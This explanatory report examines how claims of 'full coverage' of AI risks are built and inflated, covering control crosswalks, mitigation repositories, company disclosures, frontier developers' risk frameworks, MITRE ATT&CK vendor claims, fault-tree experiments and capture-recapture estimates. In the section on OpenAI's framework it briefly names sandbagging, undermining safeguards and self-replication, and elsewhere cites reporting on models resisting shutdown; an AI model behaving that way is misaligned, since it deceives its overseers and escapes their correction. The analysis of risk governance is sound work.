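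Showing full coverage also requires checking that each item in a standard has a matching control. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, promises "full coverage" from its AEGIS framework because every AEGIS control refers to both NIST and ISO, the international standards body. But 50 controls could all refer to the same NIST item and leave the other 71 without any. AEGIS may well cover every item, but the references alone don't show that it does.

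One control can also account for many matches. Forrester matches 33 items to a single control, which calls for an AI governance and oversight function. If a company's oversight committee stopped meeting, all 33 matches would no longer provide protection, though some of the items may also have other controls.

### Four states of a control

A company may have named a risk, assigned a control to it, put that control into operation, or shown that the control works. Suppose the invented company with the customer-service chatbot now uses a list of 20 risks. Its own documents name 18 of them and omit electricity use and job losses. It has assigned controls to 15.

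For six of those 15 risks, the only control is a rule that an employee must check each answer before the customer sees it. The company never hired enough people to do this, so customers receive the answers unchecked. That leaves nine with a control in operation. For three of the nine, testers have compared the chatbot's behaviour with and without the control and found that the control clearly improved it.

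| State | Evidence needed | Risks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | The risk appears in the company's documents | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Assigned a control | Someone has matched a control to the risk | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Control in operation | Logs or inspections show the control running | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Control shown to work | Tests show that the control reduces the harm | 3 of 20 | 15% |

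The last state needs a threshold too, because the company has to decide how large a reduction in harm is enough.

The states do not always occur in order. A filter bought to block violent content might also block instructions for self-harm, even if nobody had matched it to that risk. A crosswalk can therefore understate protection as well as overstate it.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for people under 18, uses a similar scale. It records whether each countermeasure was proposed, designed or implemented, or evaluated. The middle stage includes both designs and working products, and a countermeasure can reach the last stage without performing well in its evaluation.

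Moving from the second state to the third is harder than it looks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that standards have multiplied but that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance. Company dashboards often don't help. *The Security Metrics That Lie*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that these dashboards count activity, such as policies implemented and controls deployed, and that their figures can improve while a company's exposure to AI risks grows.

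Software can produce some of the evidence that a control is operating. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a paper on AI governance in transport, describes the same team's earlier system, which builds five compliance checks into AI development and produces a signed record of the results. Such a record is good evidence that a check ran, but it cannot show that the check was a good one.

### The Unified Control Framework

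*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) aims to reduce the number of overlapping rules that companies face. The three work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They argue that existing risk frameworks deal with isolated subjects, that laws differ between jurisdictions even when their ideas are similar, and that high-level standards give too little practical guidance. This adds costs for companies that want to follow all of them.

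*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) reports a framework with 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls, checked against Colorado's AI Act. If every scenario has a control, at least one control must serve more than one scenario. Sharing controls reduces the number needed, but neglecting a shared control could leave several risks exposed.

The Colorado check is evidence that the controls fit one law's requirements, but it does not test whether they reduce harm. *The Authority Resolution Framework* adds that a control can match a regulation perfectly and still go unenforced, and that Eisenberg and colleagues place independent verification outside their framework's scope. This criticism comes from a paper promoting its own way of catching unenforced controls, but it also calls the Unified Control Framework the most operationally mature work of its kind.

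Credo AI has since built a larger version, the Harmonized Controls Framework. In a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, Eisenberg says it connects more than 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. If the new list keeps all 50 old scenarios, a company with only the 42 old controls could drop from 100% coverage to less than 63%.

The new framework draws partly on MIT's lists of risks and mitigations, so a high score on the MIT taxonomy would partly reflect its origins, as AIR-Bench's full score on AIR 2024 did.

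### MIT's list of 2,206 mitigations

In 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks from AI?* introduced the AI Risk Mitigation Repository, the largest collection of proposed responses to AI risk. A mitigation is an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful, including actions by governments as well as companies' controls. The team screened more than 12,000 records, considered another 90 documents experts nominated, and kept 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026. It took 2,206 mitigations from these frameworks.

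The team used a language model to code each mitigation by the risk it addresses, who should carry it out and when, and checked its output against human reviewers. A company worried about fraud can therefore look up the mitigations others have proposed for it and compare them with its own controls.

The number of mitigations listed for a risk is a poor measure of protection. The repository records what its sources propose, and the MIT team warns that it does not show which measures organisations use or how well they work. Fifty mitigations for one risk could include many versions of the same idea. The team also excluded documents about a single risk, sector or type of AI system, so the repository would leave out a specialist guide to preventing the misuse of AI in biology.

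The first version, released in July 2025, was much smaller, with 831 mitigations from 13 documents. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) reported that many of these mitigations did not specify which type of risk they were meant to address. This makes coverage hard to measure, because someone has to match those mitigations to risks, and a generous reader could match a general measure such as "conduct risk management" to every risk on a list.

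That category was very broad. It held 125 of the 831 mitigations, from formal hazard analysis to checks on suppliers. The team warned that an organisation could claim to be managing AI risks if it did almost anything to identify or reduce them. Measures to align models with human goals and values were rare.

MIT now proposes a reporting standard, PRIMER, for describing mitigations consistently. If companies adopt it, outsiders should find it easier to compare what different companies have done, but a consistent description of a mitigation is not evidence that the mitigation works.

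Lists of mitigations also have gaps. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared the 2025 MIT taxonomy with what organisations did after real AI incidents, and had to add nine subcategories to the original 23. A control framework that covered all 23 original subcategories but none of the new ones would drop from 100% coverage to 72%. Some of that drop might not matter, because the responses classified in the paper included denial, which no company should aim to cover.

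### Scoring standards by what they leave out

Researchers can also report the share of risks that a standard fails to address. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) does this for three documents: NIST's AI risk framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers went through the documents line by line, and four industry experts validated the results. According to a summary on the research group's website, the paper reports 136 concerns across the three documents and finds that NIST's framework fails to address 69.23% of identified risks.

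The same research team therefore wrote the list of concerns and judged the documents against it, though the experts' review gives some protection against mistakes.

The 69.23% score also cannot be a simple share of all 136 concerns, because 94 out of 136 is 69.12% and 95 is 69.85%. For any total up to 136, a simple count gives 69.23% only if the total is a multiple of 13, such as 9 out of 13 or 90 out of 130. Changing the verdict on one concern would move the score by nearly 8 percentage points if the total were 13, but by less than 1 if it were 130.

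A different list of concerns could change the score. Suppose 18 of 26 concerns were unaddressed, or 69%. Splitting each of those 18 into two narrower ones would raise the unaddressed share to 36 out of 44, or 82%. Adding 26 concerns about subjects such as documentation and staff training, 20 of which NIST addressed, to the original list would lower it to 24 out of 52, or 46%.

None of the three documents deals only with security, which partly explains a low score on security concerns. The finding is still useful to anyone who relies on one of them for security. A company could follow every item in NIST's framework and report 100% coverage of it. If it did nothing more, and the researchers' judgements are right, it would have addressed only about 31% of the concerns they counted against that framework.

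### What laws and policies mention

MIT researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have done the same kind of matching for laws. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that they matched more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's collection of AI laws and policies, to several taxonomies, which cover risks, sectors, stages of an AI system's life and other subjects.

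A count of documents per risk mostly measures naming, the first of the four states. One law might mention discrimination in its introduction while another bans it and sets fines, yet both could count as covering the subject. The mapping records legislative status, so readers can separate enacted laws from proposals. AGORA consists mostly of US documents, so a risk that looks neglected in AGORA may have strong rules in other countries.

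### What companies disclose

The share of company reports that cover AI risk depends heavily on how much detail counts as coverage. *The AI Risk Observatory*, whose AI risk labels appeared earlier, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies incorporated and listed in the UK. It found that 41.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, meaning that they described a specific way the harm could arise, together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

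In every 1,000 reports, about 412 mention the risk and 43 give real detail. The researchers rated most of the other 369 moderate rather than boilerplate. A threshold between mentioning the risk and giving real detail would give a figure between 4.3% and 41.2%.

The gap between the two figures has widened every year because more companies are mentioning AI risk. About 10% of the reports that mention it have been substantive throughout, so the number of thin disclosures has grown as well. The wider gap does not mean that the typical disclosure has got worse.

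These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't measure how many different risks each company considered. They also depend on which companies are included. Reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market disclosed AI risk at nine times the rate of those from AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. Even a substantive disclosure can describe a control that doesn't work. The reports contained almost no accounts of actual harm, and the researchers conclude that annual reports are unsuitable for detecting incidents.

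Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted individual risks in *Unmitigated?*, searching the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. A language model coded the passages, and people then checked the classification for every company and risk.

Among the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one risk. Their combined coverage looks impressive, because 20 of the 24 risks (83%) appear in at least one company's documents. The average company acknowledged only 2.9 of the 24, or 12%. The combined figure also depends on the threshold:

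| Companies that must acknowledge a risk, out of 100 | Risks that count as covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| 10 | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| 25 | 5 of 24 | 21% |
| 50 | 0 of 24 | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared the risks that companies mentioned with a survey of 272 specialists and found no clear relationship between a risk's expected severity and how many companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 2 acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. The sample excludes several leading AI developers because their shares are not publicly traded.

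A company may manage a risk without announcing it, so silence is weak evidence that it is doing nothing. Acknowledging a risk is also weak evidence of acting on it. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to match each company's mitigations to the risks they addressed, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some mitigation and 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues recommend reporting rules under which companies would state which risks they face and which mitigations address each one.

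### When a crosswalk is useful

Crosswalks are still worth making. When a company lines up its controls against someone else's list, a row with no control reveals a gap the company may not have noticed. They can also spare companies from repeating the same audit. If the EU's AI Act, an ISO standard and NIST's framework all call for records of human oversight, one set of records might satisfy all three.

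The savings are real only if the three requirements are similar enough for the same evidence to meet them all. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a crosswalk of those three documents in which each control is linked to its source clauses and supporting evidence. An auditor can then check each claimed match instead of relying on a ticked box. The proposal also keeps each document's risk classification of a system, so a company cannot use a good test result to hide that its system is legally classified as high-risk.

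Recording what a match leaves out is just as important. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AICM v1 / Coverage Analysis* compares general security controls with a list of AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It matches the alliance's requirement for risk-based audit planning to existing controls on risk assessment, but notes that these do not address dangers specific to AI, such as biased training data or a model whose performance drifts over time. Without that note, a company might reuse last year's security audit and not know what else to examine.

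Shared evidence is riskier when several organisations run parts of the same system. *UGAF-ITS* concerns transport systems that no single organisation fully controls. A carmaker's records might show that its software passed every check, but they could not show that a city had secured the roadside sensors the software relied on. A crosswalk for such a system needs to state who operates each control, and the evidence has to come from that operator.

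## How can a list be chosen to make coverage look complete?

Any test suite covers 100% of a list of the things it tests. Adding enough untested categories to that list would bring the same suite's coverage close to zero. A coverage percentage is therefore evidence of completeness only if there is a good reason for using that particular list.

### Why a list can produce almost any score

The invented company's eight chatbot tests covered 8 of 16 risk categories, or 50%. If the company deletes the eight untested categories, coverage rises to 100%. If a critic instead splits each untested category into 100 narrower ones, the list grows to 808 categories and coverage falls to about 1%, although both the critic's list and the original describe the same risks.

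Suppose a list has *a* categories with at least one test and *b* categories with none. Then

coverage = 100 × *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Coverage is 100% when *b* is zero, and it approaches zero as *b* grows. Someone who wants a score of 37% can sort the suite's questions into 37 categories and add 63 untested ones. With 100 different questions, every whole percentage from 1 to 100 is possible. The method works on any suite, because every suite leaves some risks untested.

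Weighting each category by its expected harm would stop the critic's trick, since the 100 narrower categories would share the weight of the original. But a list-maker could still leave risks out, and would also choose the weights.

If a company reports 92% coverage and doesn't justify its list, its testing could be thorough or nearly worthless.

### Six ways to raise a score without running a test

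Suppose the company now lists ten risks. It has tests for six: leaks of personal data, hidden instructions that hijack the chatbot, false information, abusive language, help with fraud, and discrimination. It has no tests for encouraging self-harm, manipulating customers, overreliance or electricity use. Coverage is therefore 60%, and each change below raises it.

| What the company does | Count | Coverage |
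|---|---|---|
| Writes the list after the tests, naming only the subjects it tested | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Merges weak categories into strong ones, putting self-harm with abusive language and manipulation with fraud | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Reports only the broadest level: security, harmful content, deception, and effects on people and society | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Declares manipulation and overreliance out of scope because they are hard to test | 6 of 8 | 75% |
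| Drops electricity use from this year's edition of the list | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Counts partial matches, so that the fraud test also covers manipulation and the false information test also covers overreliance | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The company could reach full coverage through a series of small changes. It could drop electricity use (raising coverage to 67%), declare overreliance out of scope (75%), count the fraud test as covering manipulation (88%) and merge self-harm with abusive language (100%). It could defend each step. For instance, electricity use might belong in an environmental report, and overreliance is hard to test before launch.

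Some of these changes are easier to spot than others. A scope statement that excludes overreliance at least mentions it, but a reader would notice the missing electricity category only by comparing two editions. If the list was written after the tests, readers may have no way to tell, because the finished list looks the same either way.

### Security vendors and MITRE ATT&CK

Cybersecurity companies have made claims of complete coverage for years. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. According to Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026), the catalogue has over 200 techniques and more than 400 sub-techniques, and buyers should ask "100% of what, exactly?" when they hear a claim of 100% coverage.

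Many of the claims come from evaluations that MITRE runs on security products. In each round, MITRE imitates particular attackers and records what the products detect, so a round uses only some of the techniques in the catalogue. NetSPI, itself a security vendor, attributes some of the boasting to the limited number of techniques chosen. If a round used 50 techniques, a product that detected them all could advertise 100% coverage even though the round tested at most a quarter of the catalogue.

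Wolf & Company's *Using the ATT&CK Evaluations to Fill Defensive Gaps* quotes marketing lines such as "we scored 100%" and "100% automated prevention". Several of the eleven vendors in the 2025 round claimed 100% detection and coverage, according to OffSeq's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*.

MITRE describes its evaluations more narrowly in some ways. In one recent round, it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and exploits cloud systems, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. This was the first round to include attacks that began and ran inside cloud infrastructure, so a perfect score in any earlier round could not have covered them. But MITRE's technical lead also said the two scenarios together gave "a comprehensive view of today's cyber landscape", which is a broad claim to base on two groups.

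Forrester notes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* that MITRE avoids rankings and scores. It argues that detecting an attack modelled on a well-known group is the least a security product should do.

A perfect score may not be desirable. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that some techniques can be harmless, such as opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands. A product that raised an alarm every time someone opened a shell would detect the technique perfectly but overwhelm its users with false alarms. In a later round, MITRE included a test in which all the activity was harmless, as Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes.

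ATT&CK coverage should be easier to state honestly than AI risk coverage, because an outside body publishes the catalogue and numbers its entries. Vendors could still claim 100% coverage by measuring it against only one round of tests and letting buyers assume they meant the whole catalogue.

### How OpenAI's list of tracked risks has changed

Several leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the severe risks they commit to track. Changing such a list can raise or lower a coverage score, but readers cannot tell from the effect on the score why a company changed its list.

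The first version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four tracked categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which included self-improvement and the ability to survive and copy itself without human help

OpenAI called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for unknown risks. It said it had grouped the risks for practical reasons, including to keep the list fairly short. Persuasion had four levels of risk, ranging from a model about as persuasive as a poor article to one that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

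In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, where severe means that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without the most advanced AI. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

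OpenAI said it removed persuasion because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and because persuasion did not meet the criteria, which require severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI moved other risks to a new group of five "Research Categories", which it studies but does not track as closely. It moved nuclear and radiological threats there partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also moved two parts of the old autonomy category, long-range autonomy and self-replication, because it judged that it did not yet understand well enough how they could cause harm. The other two categories are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and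 undermining safeguards.

The new version therefore names eight categories, more than the 2023 list, but tracks only three, which is fewer than before. A suite that tested for those three would cover 100% of the tracked categories and 38% of the named ones. It would cover 75% of the four categories on the 2023 list if partial matches counted and 25% if they did not, because only cybersecurity kept its full scope.

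OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers persuasion again, because it includes all four systemic risks from the EU code, one of which is harmful manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

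The governance framework defines capability levels for three of the four risks but not for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to that risk is still at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Coverage of the EU list is therefore 100% if naming a risk is enough and 75% if the company must also define levels for it. OpenAI describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, so a stricter standard that excluded exploratory levels would lower the score further.

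When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it kept the earlier Preparedness Framework and called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### How do Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose their risks?

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said Google DeepMind had developed a new set of evaluations for the risk.

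The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research and development, together with misalignment

Google says it chose the four domains where early research suggested severe risks were most likely, and that it is still looking for others. All four have critical levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. In April 2026, Google added lower warning levels for the first and last domains only. Coverage is therefore 100% if a domain counts as covered when it has a critical level, but 50% if it must also have a warning level.

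The two companies' treatment of manipulation shows how much a risk list depends on judgement. Both focus on severe harm and accept that AI could manipulate people, but they disagree about whether manipulation belongs in their main safety frameworks.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "not designed to be comprehensive" and says it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society, and covers legal duties in separate documents. The policy's thresholds include producing known chemical or biological weapons, producing new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields.

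The research threshold shows how a list can be broader than the tests behind it. Anthropic gives four examples of fields where very rapid progress could threaten international security: energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, it evaluates only AI research. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits current systems best, is easier to assess, and could speed up progress in all the other fields. Someone who saw only a tick next to "automated research" would miss this limit, though the policy states it.

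A safety standard can also exclude some threats. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Before that, the footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published the change in its revision notes, so outsiders could see that the standard now covered fewer threats.

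### What does the AI Safety Index add?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed.

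The reviewers mainly criticized how companies would respond to the risks they list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The index also found that some companies' frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

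None of this would show up in a coverage percentage. A company could keep every risk on its list, test for each one and still weaken its promise to act on the results.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

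The institute also chose what its index covers. It gave existential safety its own domain because it considers planning for such risks a pressing need, although leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address them. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

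These choices affect the ranking. Meta came fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But Meta received a D- on current harms and the other two each received a C-, so an index limited to current harms would have ranked Meta below both.

The institute does make its choices easy to examine. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and explained why it added the other two, which concern major safety incidents and military use.

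### Can a narrow list be the right choice?

A company with limited time may do more good by studying a few severe risks thoroughly than by testing everything lightly. Suppose it has 100 days for testing and a list of 20 risks, three of which account for 80% of the expected harm. Spending five days on each risk would give 100% coverage. Spending all 100 days on the worst three would give 15% coverage but allow about 33 days for each. If those three risks need weeks of expert work, the second plan is probably better. OpenAI similarly argues that its high bar helps the most severe risks get the attention they deserve.

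OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this argument. In August, the company found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. It then required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, because of both the Astra finding and a separate security incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that the model met the threshold. A broad list with no agreed thresholds might not have led to such a strong response.

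However, a narrow list can work well for the risks it names and still need expanding. OpenAI's August announcement also said that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework. It planned to expand its monitoring, alignment and security work across all stages of training.

A list limited to measurable risks is also almost guaranteed a high testing score, because it leaves out any risk that nobody knows how to test. Under OpenAI's criteria, the company cannot track a capability unless it can build or adopt tests for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

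The criterion is reasonable for deciding where to set firm thresholds, since a threshold is little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it is a poor way to choose which risks to count when making a claim about coverage of AI risks in general. The Research Categories partly solve this problem because they include some hard-to-measure risks, so a fairer coverage figure would count those categories too.

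### How to tell prioritising from gaming

Four questions can help separate a sensible narrow list from one that makes its maker's coverage look more complete than it is. They cannot prove good faith, and a poor list could still pass all four.

**When did the company fix the list?** A list published before testing is harder to tailor to the results. OpenAI assessed Astra against categories it had published more than 16 months earlier, so it could not have chosen them to suit that model. If a list changes between two rounds of testing, readers can also calculate the new score using the old list. The invented company's score would rise from 60% to 67% if it dropped electricity use from its list, but would still be 60% on last year's list.

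Developers who choose their own risk list know their systems well, but they also benefit from a good score. Using an outside list reduces that conflict of interest. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not belong among its own tracked risks, while the independent experts who wrote the EU code included harmful manipulation. This difference shows that the result depends on who chooses the list, though it doesn't show which side was right. Outside lists may not be neutral either, since companies may lobby the people who write them or pick the published list that suits them best.

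A list can look more complete than it is when its publisher doesn't disclose what was left out and why. OpenAI's change log records the removal of persuasion, and the framework explains it, so critics can argue with the decision. If the company had published its three categories without this record and withdrawn the old version, many readers would not have known that persuasion had been removed.

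The most important question is whether the claim is as narrow as the list, because even a very short list is harmless if nobody overstates what it covers. A developer that tested for all three of its tracked categories can fairly say so, but the same tests wouldn't justify a claim to have tested for all severe AI risks. Similarly, a security vendor could report that its product detected every technique MITRE used to imitate two named attackers. That would be less impressive than "100% coverage", but buyers would know what the product had been shown to do.

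## Why are missing risks hard to notice, and can they be counted?

People who see an incomplete list of possible failures tend to treat it as nearly complete, even after a warning that it may leave things out. In the best-known experiment, students should have attributed 47% of failures to "all other problems" but attributed only 14%. Statistical methods can estimate how much remains undiscovered after a series of tests, but they work poorly on published risk lists.

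### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches. The figures here come from their later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full diagram had six branches for why a car might fail to start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a seventh line for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each line accounted for. One group of 93 saw the full diagram, and two groups of 29 and 26 each saw a version with three branches removed. Every group read in the instructions that the branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

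A student who noticed that branches were missing should have moved their share to "other". On the full diagram, students gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". With the first three removed, "other" should have received the sum of all four figures, 46.8%.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What it should have been |
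|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost as if the three missing kinds of problem, such as ignition trouble, did not exist. If they didn't, the remaining problems would make up a larger share of the total, with the battery rising to 43.2% and "other" to 12.8%. The students gave 43.2% and 14.0%.

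The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened diagram. But only 16 mechanics saw that diagram, and they still gave "other" less than half of what they should have.

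The result held in a second experiment, where people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If the same holds for AI, a short risk list could make a system look safer as well as better tested.

### Why does "other" receive too little?

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the habit of judging an event likely when examples come easily to mind. Readers get examples from a branch labelled "ignition system", which has its possible causes written underneath, but not from the line for all other problems.

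Critics attribute part of the effect to ambiguous categories. Someone who thinks of a faulty spark plug but sees no ignition branch could reasonably file it under "other engine problems", in which case they have remembered the problem but sorted it differently. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested ambiguity against two rival explanations, availability and the credibility of the story that came with the diagram.

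*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) argues that availability and ambiguity cannot fully explain the pattern. Across five studies, people's estimates leaned towards giving each category they saw an equal share. The paper proposes that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

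If every category gets an equal share, "other" gets 25% on a diagram with three branches plus "other", but 4% on a list of the 24 MIT subdomains plus "other". These shares are the same however much "other" contains, so a longer list could make the remainder seem smaller even if the most important risks were still missing.

*Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which people judge the description of an event and not the event itself. Each description has some level of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Then

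judged probability of A rather than B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Splitting a possibility into named parts tends to raise its support. In an invented example, the risks on a list have support of 60 and "some other harm" has support of 10, so the judged chance that the next harm comes from outside the list is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. The question could instead name collusion between AI systems, workers losing their skills and an agent halting its operations, followed by "some other harm". If these four have support of 8, 7, 6 and 8, the judged chance rises to 29 ÷ 89, or 33%, although the question covers the same harms.

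The effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked about frequencies (how many failures out of 100), so it may understate the effect on probability judgments.

### Do readers of AI risk lists make the same mistake?

No published experiment appears to have removed categories from an AI risk list and measured whether readers noticed. The car experiments suggest that many would not, but the tasks differ. The students had to divide 100 failures among the branches, while readers of AI risk lists rarely estimate shares, and many lists have no line for "other". A specialist can also compare several lists.

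In other ways, AI is the harder case. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that experts find mistakes by recognising cues, but that omissions are hard to find. An expert who judges a fault tree complete probably relies on memories of similar trees and what they typically left out. The mechanics had years of experience with cars that would not start, but nobody has a complete list of AI risks to learn from.

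The nearest evidence is a survey of 960 people in the United States, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), which used scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as developers collecting data improperly. The survey shows which risks come to mind, but it did not test whether people notice gaps in a list.

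A study can leave out even known risks that do not suit its methods. The chatbot survey left out heavy use of resources because it does not usually show up in a single conversation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the 24 MIT risks, but its figures omit AI welfare because the rating scale measured harm to people and institutions. Slattery and colleagues excluded two documents from an early coverage average because none of their risks fitted the MIT domains. Each decision was reasonable and openly stated, but a reader who saw only the main results would not know anything was missing.

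### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect the same document.

Suppose two red teams test a chatbot separately. Team A finds 20 types of failure, team B finds 15, and 10 types appear in both sets. Team A therefore found two-thirds of team B's 15 types. If it also found two-thirds of all the types that exist, the total is 20 ÷ ⅔, or 30. In general,

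estimated total = (types found by A × types found by B) ÷ types found by both

The teams found 25 different types between them, so the estimate implies that 5 remain unseen. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard approximate 95% range for the total goes up to about 36, so there could be anywhere from 0 to about 11 unseen types.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently. Suppose instead that both took their ideas from the same published list, and the overlap rose to 14. The estimated total would fall to 300 ÷ 14, or about 21, which is also the number of types the teams would have found. Almost nothing would seem to be missing, even though the teams would have found four fewer types than before.

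Independent teams can still get a misleading answer if some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy types of failure and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard types. On average, each team finds 20 types, 16.4 of which the other team also finds, so the formula estimates a total of about 24. The teams have found about 24 between them, so the search looks finished even though about 16 of the 40 types remain unseen, nearly all of them hard ones.

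The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team specialises in security and the other in discrimination, they might share only 2 types, and the formula would give 150.

### Estimating whether the next finding will be new

Good-Turing estimation, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only one series of findings:

chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all findings so far

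Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks involving 30 types of failure, and 12 of those types occur only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new type is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. To see why, imagine each of the 200 attacks in turn as the last one. It would have revealed a new type only if no other attack shared its type, which is true of 12 attacks.

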